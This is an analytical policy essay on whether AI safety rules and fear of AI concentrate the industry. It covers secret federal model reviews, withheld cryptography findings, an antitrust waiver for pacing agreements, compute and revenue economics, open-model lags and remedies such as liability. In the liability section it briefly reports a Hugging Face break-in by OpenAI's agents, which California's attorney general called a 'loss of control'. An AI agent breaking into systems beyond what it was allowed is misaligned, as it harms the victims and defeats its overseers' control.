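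The criticism also comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, published *What Should Be Done* on 26 June 2026. The essay describes the executive order as establishing "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The White House denies this. An official told CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The denial is hard to reconcile with later reporting. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He does not name the models or their developers, so outsiders cannot tell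 whether the process has kept out a newcomer.

The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner's analysis lists basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. This secrecy is harder on new companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have been through the process and know whom to call, but a start-up about to finish its first frontier model may not know whether the rules apply to it. It would have trouble raising money, because officials might stop its product under rules its investors had never seen.

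One leaked feature of the framework may help newcomers. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says that the framework exempts open-source models. A start-up could therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, although it would give up the income from selling exclusive access. The same report says that developers' own employees face limits on using the new model during the 30-day review. That would reduce one advantage of having a model before the public does, because a company could not spend the whole review using it to build the next one.

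De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably examine powerful models before release, but she objects that companies cannot see the rules. When the United States restricted exports of encryption, it published the key lengths at which the rules applied and kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model without revealing how it tests for them.

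Without published rules, officials can also favour some companies over others. Conner imagines a president who approves one company's model but blocks its competitor's, perhaps because his family has invested in the first company. He gives no evidence that this has happened, but he points out that it could happen in secret, and that under such a system befriending the president might be the best way to beat a competitor.

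### The cryptography findings

The year's most secretive restriction was on knowledge rather than a product. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). VandeHei reports that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had discussed the problem privately with officials since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

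The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt the research and leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report. It is unclear how far the companies complied. They argued in a statement that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", from which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) inferred that they were still running tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that they did restrict access to the research and withhold their methods.

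The case for keeping the details private is strong. Replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government networks takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses, and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers long before most organisations could protect themselves.

Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, sees the secrecy differently and thinks AI will inevitably discover back doors that the NSA hid in encryption standards. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) explains why people take such suspicions seriously. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator into an official standard, and the government withdrew its recommendation of the generator in 2014. The NSA both protects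 codes and breaks them, so it has mixed motives when it asks researchers to stop.

Massie also raised the concentration concern in an exchange on 2 December about restrictions on AI chips. A reporter asked him whether AI could kill everyone. He said no, and that some AI executives want people to believe it could "so that you can't have it in your house". He called the whole effort an attempt to keep power "among a limited set of people". The clip drew 7.9 million views.

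The cryptography findings only partly fit his theory. For months, a few companies and an intelligence agency knew something important that nobody else knew. But all of them then urged the public to move to encryption that this knowledge doesn't help break, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to keep an advantage. Until most organisations have moved, the public still has to trust those few not to use what they know.

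### The request for an antitrust waiver

Limits on access leave companies free to keep improving their models in private. In September, several of their leaders proposed limiting the pace of development as well. Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could legally discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

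The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company may slow down on its own, because its customers can leave for a faster competitor, but if all the leading companies agree to slow down, customers have no better alternative. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

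A sincere proposal for AI companies to slow down can look much like a cartel. Suppose five companies each spend $4 billion on a new model every six months because none dares to fall behind. If they agree to release one model a year instead, each saves $4 billion a year, while customers wait twice as long and pay the same prices. Customers are worse off in the same way whether the companies spend the extra six months making the models safe or just keep the savings.

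An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could try to show that their agreement was different, for example because it covered only tests and left each company free to decide what to build. But they would be taking a large risk if they went ahead without advance approval.

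Altman wrote that the companies didn't need to wait for a waiver to start, and Chris Lehane, another senior OpenAI executive, said the same. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and were working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Amodei and Lehane may disagree less than it seems, since Amodei wanted protection for joint limits on pace, while Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, which is much easier to defend.

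### The cartel accusation

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. After Amodei's essay, critics with very different politics, from Doctorow to The American Conservative, described the plan as a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, although they too want safety talks and propose a structure for them.

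The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a "broad exemption", while PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as narrow. The scope matters because a waiver that let companies compare safety test results would do little to protect them from competition, but one that let them agree on release dates could protect them a great deal.

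Chinese state media made a similar charge on China's behalf. China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. It correctly noted that Amodei openly hoped in his essay to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, although the newspaper speaks for a government with its own AI ambitions.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. They argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов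 проти розробників ШІ* reports that they accept that safety may require a pause, but object to replacing each company's own responsibility with collective limits. Their lead lawyer said that private deals between self-interested companies could themselves lead to a loss of control over AI.

The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed. They date it to July, when people at the leading companies signed a joint statement about competitive pressure. If this was *Pacing the Frontier*, it is weak evidence, because the signatories were individual employees and they asked the government to act. Four executives who say publicly that a slowdown would be wise have not necessarily agreed to one. Google's four releases in about a month that autumn also make it hard to believe it was keeping to a secret limit, though a company facing a lawsuit would have a strong reason not to slow down.

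### Slowing down within the law

Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks that companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the argument over the waiver suggests. The options differ in how much they could slow development:

- A company can slow down alone. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training and stopped work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight. This is legal, but competitors can take advantage of it.
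- Competitors can share information about dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do this through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect unauthorised distillation of their models.
- They can do safety research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research but does not remove it.
- They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would reassure them, although it would not stop customers from suing.
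- The government can set the limit itself. Each company would then be obeying a rule instead of keeping a promise to its competitors.

Sharing information can harm competition. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the companies' joint work against distillation, which may protect them from fraud but also makes it harder for anyone else to catch up. Companies that shared only safety test results, and published them, would also help newcomers.

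In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies cooperate on testing, where they mainly need to know what they may discuss. It would help less with a joint limit on pace, because regulators cannot suspend the Sherman Act.

A government limit is the safest of these options for the companies, but not necessarily for competition. American courts let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Five companies that privately agreed to keep out a sixth would break the law, but they could legally ask Congress for a licensing system that kept it out. Antitrust law therefore protects the public much better from a secret cartel than from the kind of regulation Stigler described.

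### How well capture explains these restrictions

The June order took Anthropic's best products off the market. Anthropic was a leading company and the one that had argued most publicly for regulation, so the order hurt an incumbent that it should have helped if incumbents had captured AI policy. The administration responsible had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and later rejected its request for a waiver. In the spring, when the government was still discussing a review process, Tom's Hardware had remarked that the government seemed to be building the kind of oversight Anthropic wanted "but with the government holding the keys".

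Officials held back models because they were worried about hacking, encryption and China, not because the public feared extinction. They learned about these dangers mostly from the companies' own tests and disclosures. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax while his officials were holding back models. This weakens the claim that scaring the public about superintelligence leads to concentration, but it does not address the broader concern that fear of any kind will.

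Access narrowed even though no incumbent had planned it. Between April and December, people at Anthropic, OpenAI, the Commerce Department, the White House and the NSA decided who could use the most capable American AI. Customers had no say in these decisions and usually got no warning. Konwinski's worry about private companies restricting access on their own fits Glasswing and the limits in Fable 5 well, but he and the other critics who focused on companies gave less attention to officials who could do the same.

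The largest companies were also the best able to withstand these interruptions, because they had older models to sell. A start-up with a single product might have lost its customers and investors before the order ended. So a system that is equally harsh on every developer could still leave fewer of them in business.

Customers can respond by using models that no American official or company can withdraw. According to the National Law Review, in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch among models. That figure covers only one platform, whose users chose it because they want to switch, and low prices probably explain more of it than fear of a shutdown. But every sudden withdrawal gives foreign companies another reason to build on models they can download.

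## Whether a few companies would dominate AI without safety rules

At the end of 2023, before any American state had a law on frontier models, OpenAI's technology already accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reach this figure in *Concentrating Intelligence* by adding ChatGPT's 39% to the 30% that went to Microsoft, which built its products on OpenAI's models. Fear of AI can't have caused much of this concentration. The paper explains how ordinary economic forces could leave a few companies in control of AI, and nearly all of its reasons would still apply if nobody feared the technology.

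### The cost of developing a model

A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and relatively little to run it. The more customers it has, the more thinly it can spread the fixed costs. If a model costs $2 billion to develop and $50 a year to run for each customer, a developer with 100 million customers needs $70 from each to break even in a year, while one with 10 million needs $250. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so the biggest developers can spread the cost across industries too.

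The size of the fixed cost depends on what one counts. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates that the most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is slower growth than before. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on frontier training had tripled every year, which would have multiplied the cost by about forty over the same period. But the leading companies now publish little about how they train their models, so Poleg's figures may miss the most expensive runs.

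The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. This explains how a training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars while Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

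Followers might be able to skip much of that research. If OpenAI's competitors had known exactly which ideas worked, they could in principle have repeated its 2024 results for $500 million. If followers do skip research, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than OpenAI does. Denain and Wu checked this for two Chinese developers that had published their accounts. MiniMax spent a larger share (23%), but Z.ai's 12% was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion. In roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million, each less than 5% of what OpenAI spent.

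In the simple model of entry described earlier, rising costs leave room for fewer companies only if they rise faster than the industry's revenue. Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 which would grow faster. At Anthropic, revenue has grown faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models, or about $1.50 on computing for every dollar of its $4.5 billion in revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure and had $17 billion in revenue, or about 60 cents for every dollar of revenue. A market growing like this could support more developers if new ones could win some of the revenue.

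### Chips, data centres and capital

Chips were far more concentrated than models when Korinek and Vipra wrote. By one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and no AI safety rule had caused that. Leading chips are extremely expensive to design, and several stages of making them each have a near-monopolist. Nvidia has more competition now. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter's total.

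A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The leading developers themselves use much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of H100s:

| Developer | Computing power used | 90% range | Share of the world's total |
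|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares are based on a world total of 16 million, a rough estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that assumes new chips take three months to install. If they took six, the total would be closer to 12 million and the five developers would have had about half of it instead of 38%. The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between these labs and other uses. Anthropic's figure is less certain than OpenAI's because it relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for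 its investors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The remaining chips probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models and systems that choose what people see on social media, among other things.

OpenAI and Anthropic could soon have a much larger share of the world's computing power for AI. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, because companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres and may not be able to keep increasing that spending so fast.

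While chips are scarce, whoever reserved them first has the advantage. In April, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed its video generator Sora partly to free up computing power, and that Anthropic was rationing use during busy weekday hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand was growing much faster than supply. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30%.

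That spring Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Korinek and Vipra had cited xAI as evidence of how open the market was, because it had developed one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. Elon Musk's money helped xAI reach the frontier quickly, but it had fallen behind by the time it made the deal with Anthropic.

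A newcomer that builds its own one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was already using nearly two gigawatts at the end of 2025. Renting avoids that bill, but the leading developers reserve capacity years ahead. Fortune reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its securities filing of 2 November 2026. Few start-ups could persuade a cloud company that they would meet even a small fraction of such commitments.

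Developers that rent computing power also depend on a supplier that may be a competitor. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was developing its own models, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with several other suppliers, but a small developer would find it harder to switch when every data centre is full.

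### People, customers and data

Skilled researchers are scarce too. In a study of earlier frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers want to work where there are plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away. The largest companies can also hire most of a start-up's staff at once. In March 2024 Microsoft took on Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its employees as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. None of these deals was formally a merger, which makes them harder for competition authorities to stop.

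Established technology companies can also reach customers more easily. Google and Microsoft have added AI to email and office software that people already use, while a start-up has to persuade each customer to try something new. Developers also give some customers better access for purely commercial reasons. OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. Project Glasswing gave its partners a similar advantage for security reasons, but this kind of favouritism did not start with fear of AI.

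Having more users gives an AI company less of an advantage than it gave search engines or social networks. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to one person when another joins. Conversations with users provide training data, but Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that extra data can help a trailing company more than the leader if each new batch improves a model much less than the last. Habit probably matters more, since many people pay a flat monthly fee for one chatbot and have little reason to pay for a second.

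### AI that speeds up AI research

A company with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster. If a leader is three months ahead and its private model makes its research 20% faster than its competitor's, it will be 5.4 months ahead after a year and 7.8 months ahead after two. If its research also speeds up as its lead grows, the gap will widen more quickly each year. Korinek and Vipra think this could end in a single dominant company, as long as further progress does not become too difficult.

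There are early signs of the first step. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. But their use of AI may grow much faster than the amount of research they finish. Several companies also still release models of similar ability, so none has visibly pulled far ahead of the others.

Of these forces, this one could most plausibly lead to the lasting power that 80,000 Hours fears, even without rules inspired by fear of AI. Such rules might even weaken it. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor. That would reduce the leader's advantage, while a competitor with a less capable model might not have to wait.

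### The market in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The companies count revenue differently, because Anthropic includes all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Axios had reported in October that counting partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does, added $20 billion to OpenAI's figure. If both companies counted the same way, their revenues might be fairly close.

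China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, an April 2026 post by the economics writer Noah Smith, explains that Anthropic concentrated on businesses while OpenAI built up its brand with consumers. OpenAI's main competitor for consumers is Google. In September OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, and in October Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in Google's figure but usually not in OpenAI's.

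An overall market share can therefore mislead. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that high concentration does not prove market power, since a company may win customers simply by offering a better product. A bank buying a coding agent and a student choosing a free chatbot are also in different markets. The usual sign of market power is high profit, which neither leader has yet. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, and OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

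Meta's experience shows how hard it is to catch up even with enormous resources. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers huge salaries. The model that followed, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic had released models with slightly higher scores in early February, so Meta was only about two months behind, although the margins of error overlap. In the autumn the gap was large by another measure. Artificial Analysis gave 65 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 44 to Meta's Muse Wonder, though it had not scored Meta's most capable version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta also sells a much cheaper model, so it may be able to compete on price where it can't on ability.

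### How far open models trail closed ones

The more closely open-weight models follow the frontier, the less a closed developer can charge for its lead. In the best general measurement, which covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. For example, if the best open model on 1 April was about as good as the leading model of 1 December, the gap that day was four months.

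Because test scores are noisy, the researchers repeated the comparison on many random resamples. They used a generous threshold, treating an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of the time. When they required a higher score instead, the gap grew to six months. It may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and closed developers do not release everything they have.

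Other measurements support a figure above four months:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | General impression after Kimi K3's launch | 3–5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

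AISI's result, reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, though the gap was longer on extended hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October figure, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* gives a more optimistic estimate, but it relied on Moonshot's launch materials. *How far behind are open models?* shows how much the choice of test matters. A model tuned to well-known public tests will do better on them than in customers' work. About six months is therefore a more cautious estimate than four.

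### Whether the competition will last

According to Noahpinion, the economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, wrote that the leading edge of AI had become "fiercely competitive" instead of consolidating as many other industries have.

Korinek and Vipra had found much the same in November 2024. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, no model matched GPT-4, but 14 months later 16 developers had models that surpassed its original version. Users who compared answers preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked developer's only 58% of the time. OpenAI had also cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Economists expect this when companies sell nearly identical products, because each company undercuts the others until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more customer, leaving nothing to pay for development.

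Competition continued in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar. Revolut's engineers had switched to Chinese models, and the makers of AI gadgets told Doctorow that they could switch too. OpenAI's early dominance did not last. Its technology accounted for more than two-thirds of spending in 2023, when Anthropic was one of several small competitors, but by 2026 Anthropic was earning at least as much as OpenAI.

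In December 2025 Smith wondered whether AI would become a low-margin business, but by April 2026 he thought two giants dominated it and that Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. His main reason to expect this to continue is cybersecurity. An older model may be good enough to summarise a report, because nobody is trying to make it fail. But if criminals attack a bank with the best AI available, the bank needs equally good AI to defend itself, whatever the price. Smith sees similar contests in trading, lawsuits and fraud prevention. If he is right, a six-month lead is worth much more in these contests than in office work, and the owners of a few companies could end up with most of the economy's purchasing power.

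The argument depends on which models attackers use. A bank facing only criminals with cheap open models, like some of those the National Cyber Security Centre described in November, needs good security practice and a model somewhat better than the best open one. Several companies could sell it such a model. Smith's two giants would be more likely to dominate if criminals regularly obtained frontier models.

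Fierce competition can also end in dominance by a few companies. Korinek and Vipra describe how, in many online platform markets, a first mover attracted many competitors and the companies lost money for years. When the losses became too great, most competitors dropped out, and the one or few survivors began to charge what they liked. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. This could start with a company like OpenAI, which loses more than its entire revenue and so needs investors. If they lost confidence, a richer competitor could buy it or hire its staff cheaply.

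The richest companies are also under financial strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would start spending more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations generated in cash. A crash would also fill the market with cheap chips, which could help a newcomer that still had money. Furman and Wheeler can therefore both be right, about different years. The effect on the public depends mainly on whether new companies could enter after a crash and undercut the survivors.

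### What fear adds

So far, safety laws have probably added very little to these forces. In the earlier example, compliance staff cost a company $20 million a year, while Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on computing. Licensing would be different because it could keep out even a well-funded newcomer. xAI came close to the frontier by spending heavily, but could not have done so if a regulator had refused it permission.

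Fear's effect on concentration is difficult to measure because the models that frighten people most are the most capable ones, which also tend to be the most expensive to develop. Rules may therefore become stricter just as the number of developers falls, even if the rules didn't cause the fall. Concentration can also lead to regulation, since a government finds it easier to regulate five companies than fifty. And fear can increase concentration without any rules. For example, a bank that buys the most expensive model because it is afraid of hackers adds to the leading company's revenue.

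Comparing countries provides only weak evidence on this question. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, but the two countries differ in much more than their attitudes to AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. One reason is that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Europe has stricter rules than the United States and fewer frontier developers, but it already had fewer before the rules existed.

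It would be more useful to compare how two groups of companies change over time when a new rule covers only one of them. For example, suppose a law covers only developers above a threshold, and the number below it grows from 40 to 48 after the law takes effect. Without the law, the number above it might have grown by the same 20%, from 10 to 12. If it fell to 9 instead, the law might be the reason there are three fewer than expected. Comparing New York with California would reveal almost nothing, even though New York's law takes effect a year later, because the same few companies sell in both states. There are also so few developers at the frontier that a single bankruptcy could look like the effect of a law.

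Sudden restrictions make better experiments because their effects can be observed before costs or technology change. Officials took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days in June. Records of what its customers used instead could show whether they moved to other large American developers or to smaller and open ones, and how many came back. If nearly all returned, a short restriction may do as little lasting damage to competition as GDPR did in most of the markets Johnson and colleagues studied.

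Another test is whether an unusual number of models fall just below a rule's threshold, as they should if developers want to avoid the rule. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly half the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. All three come from Chinese developers with limited access to chips, so the reason may be a shortage of computing power rather than avoidance. If these developers get more chips and their next models pass the threshold, the shortage was probably the reason, but if the models keep stopping just short of it, the rule is more likely the reason. Outsiders cannot yet run this test on the newest models from the leading American companies, because those companies do not publish how much computing power they used.

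## Ways to limit the dangers of AI without entrenching a few companies

A safety rule protects incumbents most when it costs every developer the same amount or lets someone deny newcomers permission to compete. Some ways of making AI safer avoid both problems. Others would directly weaken the largest companies but might leave more developers racing one another.

### Making developers pay for harm

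Erick Erickson objected to Amodei's plan, arguing that liability, unlike the cost of an audit, grows with the harm a product does. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and officials don't have to know which tests the developer should run.

Liability works only if the developer can pay for the damage. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $500 million a year to the public, and a developer that could pay for all the damage should be willing to spend that much on it. A start-up worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, so the same precaution saves it only $5 million a year. If the precaution costs $10 million a year, the start-up will skip it. Liability puts little burden on the start-up because the public bears most of the risk.

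Legislators could make every developer buy insurance. But the expected damage in this example is $1 billion a year, so an insurer would charge at least that, and the start-up would have to close. Insurance would still be a barrier to entry, but the premium would depend on how dangerous the model is, and a start-up with a harmless model would pay very little. The closest precedent is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared fund. The act caps what they owe, because no insurer would cover the worst case.

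California is testing how far existing law reaches. It sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agents in that case are known to be OpenAI's, but a hospital that sued after an attack by ordinary criminals would have to find out which model they had used and then show that its developer had been careless.

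Liability does little to address the risk of extinction, since no court would be left to award damages. It could also discourage open access, because a developer that had to pay for whatever strangers did with modified copies of its open-weight model might stop publishing weights. If only the person who modified the model had to pay, victims might get nothing, because few criminals could cover the damage.

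### Public computing and a research commons

Konwinski wants a research commons that would let scientists do frontier AI research without joining a private company. It would need state-of-the-art models, a lot of computing power, and money from governments and philanthropists. In July he and others at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to build one. He accepts that its budget could not match those of the largest companies, but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards designs and alignment methods that those companies overlook.

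Even a modest commons would be expensive. Matching a tenth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would take about 174,000 H100 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $3 billion a year, roughly a third of the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the research at American universities. Existing public machines are far smaller. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, England, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. Together they provide 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using.

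Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent. Telephone and computer companies had every incentive to build closed networks, he writes, but Vint Cerf helped develop shared protocols that connected them, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. The comparison has limits. Unlike sharing a protocol, running an experiment on a large model requires scarce chips, so somebody has to decide whose experiments go ahead. Open protocols also didn't stop Google and Amazon from dominating the services built on them.

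A commons would help reduce the risk of losing control of AI if independent scientists used it to find faults in companies' models. If it also trained its own frontier models, it would be one more developer that might lose control of one, and anything it published would speed up other developers. A government could limit the commons to testing and safety research, but then it would do much less to increase competition.

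### Equal terms and easier switching

Governments have long required telephone companies to serve all customers on published terms. A similar duty on dominant AI suppliers would stop them from favoring some customers over others. For example, Anthropic would have had to publish the criteria for joining Project Glasswing and justify refusing to help competitors build frontier models with Fable 5.

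Suppliers should still refuse some customers. A company that had to sell its best hacking tools to everybody would soon be selling them to criminals. The duty to sell therefore needs a safety exception, and someone outside the company has to judge whether a refusal was really about safety. Fable 5's limits would have been a hard case because they could both slow dangerous research and protect Anthropic's lead.

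A simpler rule would require AI companies to let customers move their data and work to a competitor. Suppose a competitor would charge a bank $500,000 a year less, but moving would cost $2 million. The bank would need four years to recover that, so it would probably stay. If moving cost $250,000, the bank would recover it in six months, and its present supplier would have to lower its price to keep the bank. American mobile companies have had to let departing customers keep their phone numbers since 2003, and the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch since September 2025.

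Switching AI providers is harder than moving a phone number. A customer could take its documents, instructions and old conversations, but the new model might respond differently to the same instructions, so a hospital, for example, would have to test everything again. If a thousand customers gave their old conversations to a competitor, it could also use them as training data to distil the model that produced them. Legislators would have to decide whether to allow this, and would face the same trade-off as with other kinds of distillation.

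### Competition enforcement

Competition authorities can block takeovers, forbid exclusive contracts and, in rare cases, ask a court to break up a company. They could also start to treat deals like Microsoft's with Inflection as mergers.

The Google search case shows that a court can limit how a company competes in AI, but the case took almost five years. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He also banned exclusive contracts, including contracts for its Gemini app, so that Google could not use its power over search to win the chatbot market. Between the government's filing in October 2020 and that order, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and dominated the market, and Anthropic caught up.

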